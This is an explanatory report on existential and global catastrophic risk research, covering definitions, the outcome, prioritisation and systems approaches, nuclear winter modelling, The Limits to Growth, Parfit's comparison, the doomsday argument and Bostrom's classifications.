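# Approaches to existential risk research and how they developed

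## What existential risk research is, and three ways of doing it

Existential risk research is the study of events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, and of how people might prevent them. Its usual subjects are nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and advanced artificial intelligence. Scientists and novelists had written about the end of the world long before, but the term "existential risk" dates from 2002. The first institutes for the subject came later, starting with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005, which has since closed. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and a handful of others followed, mostly in Britain and the United States.

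The field is still small. *The state of global catastrophic risk research* (Jehn, Engler and colleagues, 2025) searched an open catalogue of scholarly publications for "existential risk" or "global catastrophic risk" and found 3,437 documents. Some used the terms in unrelated senses, as when a doctor calls an illness an existential risk to the patient. Removing these, and documents that shared almost no references with the rest, left 1,105 to review. Output rose from about ten documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023. *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk* (Sundaram and Mani, 2025) points out that counts like this miss a good deal of work, because people in the field often publish through reports, shared documents and forum posts.

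### Existential risk and global catastrophic risk

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. This definition is based on one that the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2002, and there are competing definitions. A global catastrophic risk is a risk of serious harm on a global scale, from which recovery may be possible. Researchers often set the threshold at the death of 10% or more of humanity.

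The Black Death of the fourteenth century is an example of a global catastrophe. It killed perhaps a third of Europe's people and around a tenth of everyone then alive, but the population recovered over the following centuries. There are no past examples of an existential catastrophe. An asteroid impact would be one if it threw up enough dust to block sunlight around the world, so that harvests failed everywhere until nobody was left.

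Existential catastrophes differ from global catastrophes in their permanence more than in the number of dead. A war that killed half of humanity would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors could eventually rebuild. Jehn and colleagues mention a permanent global collapse and a long-lasting global dictatorship as outcomes that researchers judge to be about as bad as extinction. Such a dictatorship might kill comparatively few people, but it would count as existential because nobody could ever escape it.

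The 10% bar is one of several. Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković, whose edited book of 2008 brought the term "global catastrophic risk" into use, suggested ten million deaths or ten trillion dollars of economic loss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues raised the bar to 10% of the world's population in 2016. Kemp and colleagues went to 25% in 2022, and added severe disruption of critical systems such as food, because they wanted a term for catastrophes without any historical precedent. With about eight billion people alive, the three bars stand at 10 million, 800 million and 2 billion deaths, so the choice matters. Covid-19, which killed somewhere between 7 and 20 million people, may clear the lowest and comes nowhere near the others. Even the influenza of 1918, at the highest estimate of 100 million deaths, killed only 5.4% of the world's population. Sundaram and Mani call such figures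 arbitrary, which they are, but the 10% has stuck as shorthand for the scale people have in mind. (The same review puts the Black Death's toll at more than half of the world's population. That is probably a European estimate in the wrong place.)

Writers also differ on whether the two terms overlap. *Extinction of the human species* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) places extinction risks at the extreme end of a larger class, since some global catastrophes would lead to extinction and others would not. Sundaram and Mani similarly describe existential risks as a subset, but their working definition of a global catastrophic risk covers only events from which humanity could recover, which makes the two classes mutually exclusive. The nested usage is more convenient because nobody can tell in advance whether humanity would recover from a given nuclear war, so a researcher who studies such a war is studying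 both risks at once.

### Hazard, vulnerability and exposure

Much of the vocabulary for how a danger turns into a disaster comes from disaster studies, whose researchers had long studied floods and earthquakes. PreventionWeb's online guide *Understanding disaster risk* treats disaster as the result of a hazard affecting people and places that are both exposed and vulnerable.

Hazard, exposure and vulnerability all contribute to the risk faced by a family whose house stands on a river's flood plain. The hazard is the source of harm, here the flood. The exposure is the contact between the hazard and whatever it can damage, which arises here because the house stands where the water will go. The vulnerability is the weakness that lets the water do damage, such as electrical wiring at ankle height or the lack of a flood warning. The same flood over an empty meadow harms nobody. A dam upstream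 would reduce the hazard, moving house would remove the exposure, and raising the wiring would reduce the vulnerability. The family can do the last two without controlling the river.

Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, a paper that first appeared in 2018, carried the scheme over to threats to humanity as a whole. They write it as an equation:

Existential risk = hazard × vulnerability × exposure

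They multiply the three factors without assigning numbers, to show that a moderate hazard can be enough if the other two factors are large, and that reducing any one factor lowers the total. They summarize the hazard as "what kills us" and the vulnerability as "how we die".

Exposure changes meaning more than the other terms when the hazard is global rather than local. PreventionWeb defines it as the presence of people, housing and other assets in hazard-prone places. If dust filled the sky worldwide, people would have nowhere to move to, so Liu and colleagues define exposure more loosely, as the number, scope and nature of the points where a hazard meets a vulnerability. They also allow for cases where only the hazard is worth working on. If a physics experiment made this region of space uninhabitable, for example, reducing vulnerability would not help.

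### Three approaches

An engineered pandemic is an outbreak of a disease that someone has altered or designed in a laboratory. Researchers who all study this risk can be doing quite different jobs.

Researchers who take the outcome approach start by asking which end states humanity should avoid. Would the pandemic count as existential if 1% of people survived? Would it count if those survivors never rebuilt an industrial society? This work produces a definition, or a set of classes for sorting catastrophes. A typical example is Greaves's *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, which surveys four broad ways to define the term. The first is extinction, which Greaves finds useful but too narrow to cover all the cases of interest.

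Researchers who take the prioritisation approach rank risks or actions by where extra effort would do the most good. Effective altruism, a movement that tries to find out how people can do the most good with their money and time, popularised judging problems by how important, tractable and neglected they are. Suppose that danger A is twice as likely as danger B, but thousands of people already work on A and hardly anyone works on B. The next researcher may well achieve more by working on B. According to *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life* (Beard and Torres, 2024), such reasoning led many effective altruists to put the control of advanced AI first, whether or not they thought it the most likely cause of a catastrophe. Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) is a typical work. It estimates each danger's probability of causing an existential catastrophe in the coming century, with engineered pandemics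 at about 1 in 30.

The systems approach studies the networks that keep people alive, such as food supply, power, health care and government. Its practitioners ask how these could fail together and which weaknesses would let a failure spread. For the pandemic, they would ask whether power station staff and food lorry drivers would still turn up for work, and what would fail next if they did not. They produce a model of failure, sometimes a computer simulation but more often a map of components and their connections. A typical example is *Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018), which describes each scenario by the critical systems it damages, the mechanism that spreads the damage worldwide, and the failure to prevent or limit it. In its asteroid scenario, these are the food system, a dust cloud, and the lack of any technology to stop the impact.

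A ranking and a model of failure can cover the same pandemic but meet different needs. Sundaram and Mani observe that Ord's figures come without an account of the mechanism by which a pandemic would kill everyone, or of what else would have to go wrong on the way, and add that the figures were never meant to supply one. That is fair to Ord, but it leaves readers with few ways to check the 1 in 30. A map of failing systems presents a funder with the opposite problem, because it may show forty weak points and give no reason to start with any of them.

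All three approaches can draw on an older technique, single-cause analysis, which traces one danger along a causal chain to catastrophe. In the standard example, nuclear war sets cities on fire, the fires send soot into the upper atmosphere, and famine follows. Beard and Torres call this technique the "etiological approach". Someone ranking risks needs at least a rough causal chain to estimate a probability. Systems researchers also use such chains but object to stopping there.

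The labels describe pieces of work, not camps of people, and a single paper can define a class of outcomes, model the routes into it and rank the remedies. Bostrom's 2002 paper does outcome work when it sorts existential catastrophes into four classes by their outcome. It also gives altruists a rule for setting priorities, which is to maximise the probability of an "okay outcome", meaning one without an existential disaster. Avin and colleagues present their map of failing systems partly as an aid to prioritisation, because it shows where different scenarios pass through the same weak point.

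The field has no agreed taxonomy of its own methods, and the threefold division is a descriptive convenience. A fairly similar division appears in Taggart (2023), *Taking stock of systems for organizing existential and global catastrophic risks*, which finds that the literature organises risks by their consequences, by their sources or causes, or by the way they unfold and interact with human systems. The first roughly matches the outcome approach, and the last matches the systems approach. But sorting risks by cause differs from the remaining approach, which ranks them by the value of extra effort. Taggart treats prioritisation as a task for policymakers that classifying risks by consequences makes easier.

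### Sorting the research and sorting the risks

Taggart's scheme sorts risks, whereas "outcome", "prioritisation" and "systems" sort research, and the two are easy to confuse. Whether a danger is natural or human-made is a fact about the danger. Bostrom and Ćirković arranged their 2008 book by the origin of the risk, with one part each for risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. An engineered pandemic belongs under hostile acts if someone released the pathogen on purpose and under unintended consequences if it escaped, whether the person studying it wants a definition, a ranking or a model.

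The separation is imperfect because the choice of approach can change how a risk looks. An asteroid looks like a clear example of a natural risk to someone tracing the chain from impact to extinction. But Beard (2023), in *Afterword*, the closing chapter of a collection on global risk, argues that asteroids and volcanoes are far more dangerous than they need to be because of how people have designed critical infrastructure. On that view, much of the risk from an asteroid is human-made.

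Existential risk research can be sorted into approaches, by what it does, or into what Beard and Torres call waves, by when and from which community it arose. They argue that the field has passed through three waves since 2002, each with its own definitions, values, ways of classifying risks, and methods. On their account, the first came out of transhumanism (the view that humans should use technology to go beyond their biological limits) and utilitarian ethics, the second out of effective altruism and longtermism (the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority), and the third out of contact with disaster studies, environmental science and public policy. They do not claim that later waves replaced earlier ones or that each was a cohesive school, and they note that many scholars moved between waves.

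The outcome, prioritisation and systems approaches correspond to these waves in that order, but only roughly. In 1972 the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists, economists and officials, published *The Limits to Growth*, which used a computer model of world population, consumption and pollution. This was systems work, and it came out thirty years before Beard and Torres's first wave began. Beard also acknowledges that other scholars tell the field's history differently. This report considers whether the wave claim holds after presenting the evidence on each approach.

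## Before 2002: single dangers, world models and the doomsday argument

Bostrom's 2002 paper gave the field its name, but most of the field's methods are older, so when Beard and Torres's first wave began depends partly on how it is defined. Before 2002, atmospheric scientists had traced a single danger from its cause to a possible catastrophe, a team of modellers had simulated the world economy as one connected system, and philosophers had asked how bad human extinction would be and how likely it is. The prioritisation approach had the least early work. Estimates of the stakes and of the probability of disaster had both been published by 1996, but hardly anyone had combined them to decide what the next researcher should work on.

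### The concerned scientists

Physicists who had worked on the first atomic bombs founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in Chicago in 1945, a few months after the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Two years later the artist Martyl Langsdorf drew the Doomsday Clock for its cover, with the hands close to midnight as a warning that humanity might destroy itself. The editor moved the hands from seven to three minutes to midnight after the Soviet Union tested its first nuclear weapon in 1949 (Beard and Bronson, 2023, *A Brief History of Existential Risk*).

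In the Russell-Einstein manifesto of 1955, the philosopher Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other prominent scientists warned that a war with hydrogen bombs "might possibly put an end to the human race". They feared that the bombs would spread radioactive particles around the world and that most people would die slowly of disease. The manifesto led to the Pugwash Conferences, which from 1957 brought together scientists from both sides of the Cold War and did background work for the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963. Pugwash is still active, and its collection *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) contains papers from a workshop it helped to run in Stockholm that June.

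These scientists mostly used single-cause analysis, and they wanted to remove the cause. Beard and Torres note that the scientists often opposed measures to reduce vulnerability or exposure, such as civil defence and famine relief. They feared that these would not work, and that leaders who felt protected would take more risks. That is a reasonable position for a campaigner, but it leaves out vulnerability and exposure, two of the three factors that determine how many people die.

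### Nuclear winter, link by link

The best-developed example of single-cause analysis is the nuclear winter argument, which holds that soot from burning cities would reach the stratosphere (the dry layer above the weather) and block enough sunlight to make crops fail, causing famine. In 1982, Paul Crutzen and John Birks estimated how much sunlight the smoke from burning forests might block. Turco, Toon and colleagues (1983) then calculated the effect on temperature in *Nuclear Winter*. The five authors, who included the astronomer Carl Sagan, had previously studied volcanic eruptions, asteroid impacts and dust storms on Mars.

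They began with a war of 5,000 megatons, where one megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT. A fifth of this fell on cities and industry and the rest on military targets. To find the smoke, they multiplied the area burned by the fuel that burns on each square metre, the share of that fuel which turns into fine smoke, and the share of the smoke that rain does not wash out at once. Levi and Rothman, in *Nuclear winter* (1985), a review of the early research, set out the inputs:

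| Where the fires burn | Area (km²) | Fuel burned (kg per m²) | Share that becomes smoke | Share left after rain | Smoke (million tonnes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| City centres | 12,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 50% | 14 |
| Outer cities | 228,000 | 15 | 4.5% | 75% | 115 |
| Forests | 500,000 | 5 | 3.2% | 100% | 81 |

The total is 210 million tonnes, or about 225 million with smouldering fires included. More than half comes from the outer parts of cities.

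The loss of sunlight follows from simple arithmetic. The Northern Hemisphere covers about 255 million square kilometres, so 210 million tonnes of smoke spread evenly over it comes to roughly 0.8 grams above each square metre. Turco and colleagues assumed that a gram of this smoke absorbs as much light as a black sheet of two square metres. Multiplying the two figures gives an "optical depth" of about 1.6, and the share of direct sunlight that gets through is

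e^(−optical depth / cos z)

where z is the angle between the sun and the point directly overhead. With the sun overhead, 20% gets through. With the sun 60 degrees lower, the light crosses twice as much smoke and only 4% gets through, even before counting the light that the smoke scatters away.

Soot blocks incoming sunlight but lets most of the ground's heat escape, so the surface cools. In the 1983 model, the temperature over land fell by about 30 °C within 20 days and was still below normal a year later. The abstract of *Nuclear Winter* gives the temperatures reached, −15 to −25 °C, which readers sometimes mistake for the size of the drop.

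How long the cold lasts depends on where the soot ends up. Rain clears the lower atmosphere within weeks, but particles in the stratosphere can stay for years. The 1983 study placed most of its smoke low in the atmosphere and relied on dust from the explosions to prolong the cooling. Later modellers found that soot can rise because it absorbs sunlight and warms up. Levi and Rothman describe one simulation of a July war in which ten times as much smoke remained in the air after about three weeks as in a model without this effect.

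The 1983 study modelled the climate but did not calculate what would happen to crops. Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022) did so almost forty years later in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They modelled how six amounts of soot, from 5 to 150 million tonnes, would affect the climate, crops and fisheries. In their smallest war, between India and Pakistan, world calorie production falls by about 7%. In the largest, between the United States and Russia, it falls by 90% within about four years, as Common Dreams (2022) reported. Xia and colleagues estimate that more than 5 billion people could die in the largest war, and more than 2 billion in a larger version of the war between India and Pakistan.

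These are estimates of how many people the remaining food could not feed. According to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*, the smallest scenario leads to 255 million deaths if international trade stops and everyone else receives just enough food to survive. The death toll therefore depends on trade and politics as well as on soot. The same loss of sunlight would kill fewer people if governments kept shipping grain, and more if those with food took more than the minimum.

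### The dispute over nuclear winter

Critics objected that the original model treated the atmosphere as a single vertical column, with no oceans or winds, and spread the smoke instantly over the whole hemisphere. Turco and colleagues themselves estimated that oceans would make the cooling about 30% smaller in the middle of continents and 70% smaller near coasts.

They also claimed that as little as 100 megatons, exploded over city centres, could bring months of freezing temperatures. Levi and Rothman showed that this result came partly from a change of inputs. The 100-megaton case assumed twice as much fuel per square metre as the study's baseline, counted twice the share of each city as its centre, and more than doubled the smoke that survived rain and burning. Together, these changes produced nearly ten times as much smoke as the baseline figures would have. Although the total yield was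 small, the attack would also have to hit the centres of about 1,000 cities, home to more than 500 million people.

Levi and Rothman then combined the uncertainties in the main calculation and found that a full-scale war could produce between 4 and 318 million tonnes of smoke. This eightyfold range does not include any uncertainty from modelling the climate.

In 1990, Turco, Toon and colleagues revisited their original predictions in *Climate and Smoke*. They put the average summer cooling over land in the northern mid-latitudes at 10 to 20 °C, with up to 35 °C in places. They said that the predictions had changed little because the corrections had largely offset each other. Buildings contained only a third to a half as much timber as the earliest estimates had assumed, but the smoke contained more soot and rain removed less of it. That is possible, but because most of the inputs had changed,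 the similar result supports the original predictions less than it would have if those inputs had been right.

The politics made the dispute harder to settle. Sagan announced the findings in *Parade*, a popular magazine, in October 1983, before *Science* published the paper. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan (1983) called for cuts that would leave only a small percentage of existing arsenals. The physicist Edward Teller, who favoured a strong nuclear force, called Sagan a "propagandizer". In a 1985 report to Congress, the US Department of Defense concluded that the possible effects on climate only strengthened the case for existing policy. *Whatever Happened to Nuclear Winter?* (Scouras, Ice and Proper, 2024) recounts how research almost stopped after the Cold War and revived in 2007, when several of the same scientists began to model a war between India and Pakistan.

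Experts' disagreement is now clearest in their studies of that smaller war. Mills and colleagues calculated that it would cool the world by 1.1 °C in the first year and by 1.6 °C after five. In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, one of the US nuclear weapons laboratories, used the same war and the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. The two teams differed over the fires, with Reisner's group modelling one that sent much less soot to high altitude. Their critics replied that it was not typical of the mass fires that would follow an attack on a crowded city. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues, at the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, tried to resolve the disagreement and found more cooling than Reisner's group had, but for a shorter time than Mills's group had.

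Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, points out that scientists' views have tended to differ by employer, with those at universities predicting severe cooling and those at weapons laboratories doubting it. Livermore is a partial exception, since it is a weapons laboratory but its result was intermediate.

A committee of the US National Academies reviewed the whole chain of effects at the request of Congress. Its report, *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), contains no new modelling and no estimate of deaths. The committee found that uncertainty builds up along the chain and is relatively large for the fires and their smoke and for the response of societies. Many earlier studies, it noted, had assumed tens of thousands of powerful warheads, far more than countries now have. It proposed that future studies assume 2,000 warheads for a large-scale war.

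Researchers largely agree that a large amount of soot in the stratosphere would cool the whole planet. In models, 150 million tonnes lowers temperatures by 7 to 8 °C for years. Researchers disagree about whether burning cities would put that much soot there. Some of the missing evidence would be fairly easy to collect. Nobody has measured the smoke from burning buildings, and no US agency has set up a research programme, according to CISAC's *The Science of Nuclear Winter* (2026). That page announces an October 2026 lecture by Brian Toon, who co-wrote the 1983 paper. A United Nations panel is still at work, and Ross expects its report in 2027.

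Some estimates of the death toll are well above 5 billion. According to CISAC's announcement of Toon's lecture, deaths from environmental change and the breakdown of society could approach the population of the planet. *Extinction of the human species* nevertheless judges that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly. Researchers cannot use soot models to determine whether any survivors could rebuild.

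### The Limits to Growth

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) described a collapse without the kind of trigger, such as a war, that single-cause analysis needs. The Club of Rome had commissioned the study from a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included Donella and Dennis Meadows. Their computer model, World3, tracked population, industry, food, pollution and non-renewable resources from 1900 to 2100.

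The five quantities affect one another through feedback loops. Some amplify growth, because more people have more children and more factories produce more of the machinery needed to build factories. Others hold growth back. When food per person falls, death rates rise. Pollution shortens lives and damages farmland. As the richest ores run out, mining takes a larger share of industrial capital, which leaves less for replacing worn-out factories. Many of these restraining effects arrive late. Pollution may take decades to do its full damage, and a population with many children keeps growing for a generation after birth rates fall. The modelled world can therefore grow past the level it can sustain before anything slows it down.

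The authors used chromium, a metal in stainless steel, to show why large reserves help less than people expect. At the rate of use around 1970, known reserves would last 420 years. If use grew by 2.6% a year, they would last

ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) / 0.026 ≈ 95 years

Five times the reserves would last only 154 years, because growing demand uses up the extra metal so quickly.

In the model's standard run, which assumed no major change in how the world worked, industry grows until resources become expensive and then declines. Food and medical services decline with it, and population falls during the twenty-first century. The team then tried to prevent the collapse. When they doubled the resources, industry grew for longer and pollution caused the collapse instead. When they added unlimited energy, recycling and strict pollution control, the world ran short of farmland. The model reached a stable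 state only when they combined better technology with deliberate limits on population and industrial capital, and introduced those limits early enough. The team concluded that if trends continued, the world would reach its limits "sometime within the next one hundred years".

The main objection was that the collapse was built into the model's assumptions. A group at the University of Sussex argued in *Models of Doom* (1973) that the model let demand grow exponentially but allowed technology only one-off improvements. When the group let available resources and pollution control improve by a percent or two every year, the collapse moved far into the future or disappeared. The economist William Nordhaus made a similar case against an earlier version of the model. He pointed out that it had no prices, so scarcity could not push anyone to use less of a material or find a substitute.

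Meadows and colleagues replied that inventions and markets also take time and cost money. A rising copper price encourages people to look for substitutes, but only after copper has become scarce, and new mines and factories need capital. They also said that they had always meant the runs to show how a system behaves when it combines growth, limits and delays, not to forecast the future.

The main question is whether technology can keep improving as fast as demand grows, in every sector at once and without a long lag. A model cannot settle this, because the modeller has to assume the answer. The historical record has not settled it so far either. Graham Turner found in 2008 that thirty years of data had followed the standard run fairly closely. In 2021 Gaya Herrington found a closer fit to two other runs, one with doubled resources and one with rapid technological progress. But most of the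 runs look alike until about 2020, and the run with rapid technological progress does not end in a steep collapse, so we can infer little about what comes next from a good fit up to now.

### Parfit's comparison

Neither the nuclear winter studies nor World3 dealt with how bad the end of humanity would be. The philosopher Derek Parfit took up that question in the closing pages of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), where he compared three outcomes:

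1. Peace.
2. A nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population.
3. A nuclear war that kills everyone.

Everyone agrees that peace is best, a war that kills 99% of people is worse, and a war that kills everyone is worst. Parfit believed that the difference between killing 99% and killing everyone was "very much greater" than the difference between peace and killing 99%, though he thought most people would say the opposite.

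The death tolls alone support the majority view. About 4.8 billion people were alive in 1984, so the 99% war would kill around 4.75 billion, and killing everyone else would add another 48 million deaths. But Parfit assumed that the surviving 1% could rebuild, and the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, so killing the last 1% would destroy nearly all of the history it might have had.

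Sagan had put a number on this in 1983. If humanity survives another ten million years, with about five billion people alive at any time and each living 100 years, some 500 trillion people are still to come. If their lives count as much as those of people alive today, the loss from killing the last 1% of the population is about 100,000 times the loss from killing the first 99%.

Parfit expected two groups to agree with him. Utilitarians, who want as much well-being as possible, would mourn the lost happiness. Beard and Torres trace this thought to Henry Sidgwick, who in the nineteenth century called extinction the greatest crime a utilitarian could conceive of. The other group cares about achievements in science, art and morality, most of which might still lie ahead. People can therefore accept the argument without being utilitarians, as long as they give weight to a future that nobody alive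 will see.

Many people disagree with the argument at this point. The philosopher Jan Narveson held that morality asks us to make people happy but is "neutral about making happy people". On that view, people who never exist lose nothing, and killing the last 1% is terrible mainly because of the 48 million deaths. Parfit's assumption that the survivors would recover matters just as much. If they would die out anyway, or live as scattered foragers for ever, most of the future is lost in the 99% war too, and the difference he thought larger, between that war and one that kills everyone, almost disappears.

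In 2019, Schubert, Caviola and Faber tested a version of Parfit's comparison on the public. As he had predicted, fewer than a quarter judged the step to extinction to be the larger one. When told to assume that a surviving humanity would go on to a very long and very good future, about three quarters judged it larger. The disagreement therefore seems to be more about what the future will be like than about whether it matters.

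Parfit ranks end states without considering how the war begins, so his comparison is a small example of outcome work. Isaac Asimov had already sorted disasters partly by outcome in *A Choice of Catastrophes* (1979), from the universe becoming uninhabitable down to the loss of civilisation with humanity still alive.

### The doomsday argument

The doomsday argument is an attempt to estimate, without looking at any particular danger, how long humanity will last. The physicist Brandon Carter proposed it in the early 1980s, and the philosopher John Leslie defended it at length in *The End of the World* (1996).

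A person's birth rank is their position in the order of all human births. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so someone alive today has a birth rank near 100 billion. Suppose that two hypotheses about how many humans there will ever be start out equally likely. Under "doom soon" the total is 200 billion, and under "doom late" it is 100 trillion.

The argument needs one assumption, which is that people should reason as if they were a random pick from all the humans who will ever live. The chance of picking any particular birth rank is then 1 divided by the total:

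- On doom soon, it is 1 in 200 billion.
- On doom late, it is 1 in 100 trillion.

The likelihood ratio is 100 trillion divided by 200 billion, which is 500 to 1 in favour of doom soon. Bayes' rule for updating beliefs multiplies the starting odds by this ratio. Starting odds of 1 to 1 therefore become 500 to 1, and the probability of doom soon rises from 50% to 99.8%. A starting probability of 1% would rise to about 83%.

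The reasoning is sound for lottery tickets. Suppose one drum holds tickets numbered 1 to 200 and another holds tickets numbered 1 to 100,000. If a ticket drawn from an unknown drum has the number 100, it very probably came from the drum with fewer tickets. The dispute is over whether being born is like drawing a ticket.

Leslie did not think the argument could give a forecast on its own, because the ratio only multiplies a starting probability. That probability has to come from evidence about wars, diseases and other dangers, which Leslie surveyed at length. Leslie estimated a chance of about 30% that humanity would die out within five centuries. The book covered many dangers together and gave an overall probability, which is about as close as anyone came to the prioritisation approach before 2002, but it did not discuss how much an extra researcher could change.

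One difficulty is deciding who counts as human. If our descendants alter themselves so much that they no longer count, the total number of humans who ever live could be small because humanity had changed into something else, without anyone dying early.

In the best-known reply, Dennis Dieks, Ken Olum and others accept the calculation but argue that it leaves out the fact that you exist, which you know before considering your birth rank. If there will be 500 times as many people, there are 500 times as many chances for one of them to be you, so your existence favours doom late by 500 to 1. If the odds of doom soon against doom late start out equal, this shift makes them 1 to 500, and the doomsday shift of 500 to 1 returns them to 1 to 1. The two shifts cancel for any pair of totals larger than your birth rank, because each is the ratio of the totals. The estimate therefore stays where the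 ordinary evidence had put it.

Leslie rejected this reply, arguing that people who are never born are not waiting somewhere for a chance to exist, so there is no luck to explain. Bostrom later raised a different problem. Suppose physicists are choosing between two equally well-supported theories, one of which implies a trillion times as many observers as the other. By the reasoning of the reply, a philosopher could conclude that the theory with more observers is a trillion times more likely and tell the physicists that they don't need to run the experiment. Few people find that acceptable, but some defenders of the reply accept it in order to avoid the doomsday argument.

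## From 2002: defining the field by the outcomes to be avoided

By 2000, scientists and philosophers had warned about nuclear winter, exhausted resources, asteroids and deadly diseases, but these dangers had very different causes. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) grouped them by what each could destroy. On this view, a war, a virus and an asteroid belong together because any of them could destroy humanity's whole future.

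### Scope and intensity

Bostrom described risks by their scope (how many people they affect), their intensity (how badly they affect each person) and their probability. The first two make a grid, and existential risks fill its last cell:

| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | Existential risk |

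Besides death, "terminal" covers a lifetime in prison for one person and permanent enslavement for a people. An existential risk is therefore one whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The word "permanently" excludes many catastrophes from Bostrom's definition. He classed a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style empire lasting ten years as endurable, because humanity could eventually recover from either. He also excluded a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. Even the death toll that Xia and colleagues later estimated for such a war would not by itself make it an existential risk under his definition.

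Probability here means the best estimate people can make with what they know. Before the first atomic bomb test, some of those involved worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know this was impossible, but Bostrom counts the test as the first existential risk humans created, because nobody could rule out the disaster at the time. Research can therefore sometimes remove an existential risk without changing anything else in the world.

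He gave a practical reason for treating these risks as a separate category. People learned to manage epidemics, earthquakes and car accidents by living through many of them and adjusting. Nobody can learn from an existential disaster in this way, so precautions have to work the first time.

### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

Bostrom then sorted existential disasters into four classes by how the future is lost. Three refer to "posthumanity", the condition of people, or their successors, who have used technology to go far beyond present human limits.

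- In a **bang**, a fairly sudden disaster wipes out intelligent life. Someone might release self-replicating machines the size of bacteria, which then consume every living thing.
- In a **crunch**, people survive but never become posthuman. Civilisation might collapse after its members have used up the coal, oil and ores that are easy to reach, leaving the survivors unable to rebuild.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is a very narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. One person's mind, copied onto a computer, might improve itself until it could stop anyone else from doing the same.
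- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation gradually loses what made it valuable. Digital minds that spent time on play or art might lose ground to minds that spent everything on making copies of themselves, until only the copiers were left.

These classes build transhumanism into the definition. If ten billion people lived healthy, peaceful lives for the next million years but never altered their biology or left the Earth, Bostrom's scheme would class this as a crunch, and so as an existential disaster like extinction. Many people who want to prevent extinction would not consider that world a disaster. Bostrom accepted that, under this definition, giving up advanced technology cannot make humanity safe, because failing to develop it is itself one of the disasters.

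### The revised scheme of 2013

Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced posthumanity with "technological maturity". A civilisation is technologically mature when its productivity and its control over nature are close to the highest levels that are feasible. The four new classes roughly follow the old ones:

| Class in 2013 | What happens | Example | Closest class in 2002 |
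|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Humanity dies out before reaching technological maturity | An asteroid kills everyone | Bang |
| Permanent stagnation | Humanity survives but never reaches maturity | A stable world regime blocks new technology | Crunch |
| Flawed realisation | Humanity reaches maturity but can achieve only a small part of the possible value | Machines without consciousness replace people | Shriek |
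| Subsequent ruination | Humanity reaches maturity with good prospects and later loses them | A hostile alien civilisation attacks | Whimper |

The categories in the last row match least closely, because Bostrom moved his main 2002 example of a whimper, the slow erosion of value by competition, into flawed realisation. He reasoned that a civilisation already split into rival factions when it reaches maturity may be bound to decline from the start.

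He also revised the grid. Scope now runs from personal, local and global to "trans-generational" (many generations) and "pan-generational" (all or nearly all future generations). Severity runs from imperceptible through endurable to "crushing" (death or a permanent and drastic loss of quality of life). An existential risk is at least pan-generational in scope and crushing in severity. In a note, Bostrom added that the scales could be extended to "cosmic" scope and "hellish" severity (conditions much worse than death), but he did not explore either.

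Some of the transhumanism remained after the change of terms. The peaceful world of ten billion people still counts as a catastrophe, now classed as permanent stagnation. "Humanity" means any intelligent life that originates on Earth, so the replacement of *Homo sapiens* by another intelligent species, or by machines, does not count as extinction. It could still be a catastrophe, depending on what the successors are like.

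That dependence on values is deliberate. Anyone with enough facts could tell whether humanity had died out or stagnated, but calling a future a flawed realisation also requires judging what makes a future worth having, and Bostrom acknowledged that people disagree about this. Even extinction is not bad by definition, and he allowed that one existential catastrophe could be beneficial if it prevented a worse one.

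Bostrom argued that if nobody can be sure what the best future would be, it makes sense to keep options open until people are wiser and better at working together. He did not think humanity should stand still in the meantime. He compared it to a rocket in mid-air, which could burn just enough fuel to hover but would crash when the fuel ran out, and so does better to burn fuel faster and escape the Earth's gravity. The World3 team had looked for a stable state in which growth could safely level off, but Bostrom thought humanity's present condition was a poor place to stop.

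### The argument of "Astronomical Waste"

This leaves open how much weight existential risks should get relative to other problems. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) tried to settle that question by estimating the size of the future at stake.

The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. Suppose that the resources around an average star could support ten billion people. The number who could be alive at once is then

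10¹³ stars × 10¹⁰ people per star = 10²³ people

If each person lives for about a century, every century of delay in settling these stars means the loss of 10²³ possible lives. A century has about 3 billion seconds, so more than ten trillion possible lives are lost each second.

Bostrom's larger estimate replaces biological people with minds running on computers. He assumed that one star's energy could power 10⁴² computing operations a second and that simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁷. Each star could then run 10²⁵ minds, and the supercluster 10³⁸.

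Both figures seem to favour haste. If someone brought space settlement forward by a single second, they would add more lives than any charity could hope to save. But a delay loses only a slice of the future, while an existential catastrophe loses nearly all of it. Suppose that the stars stay usable for a billion years and that the value is spread evenly over that time. Then:

- A delay of 10 million years loses 1% of the total.
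- Raising the chance of ever getting there by one percentage point gains at least as much.

Because galaxies last for billions of years, Bostrom estimated that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth delaying space colonization by "over 10 million years". Realistic policies would change the date of colonization by years or decades. By the same arithmetic, a ten-year delay is worth accepting if it lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point. Bostrom concluded that, for a standard utilitarian, reducing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

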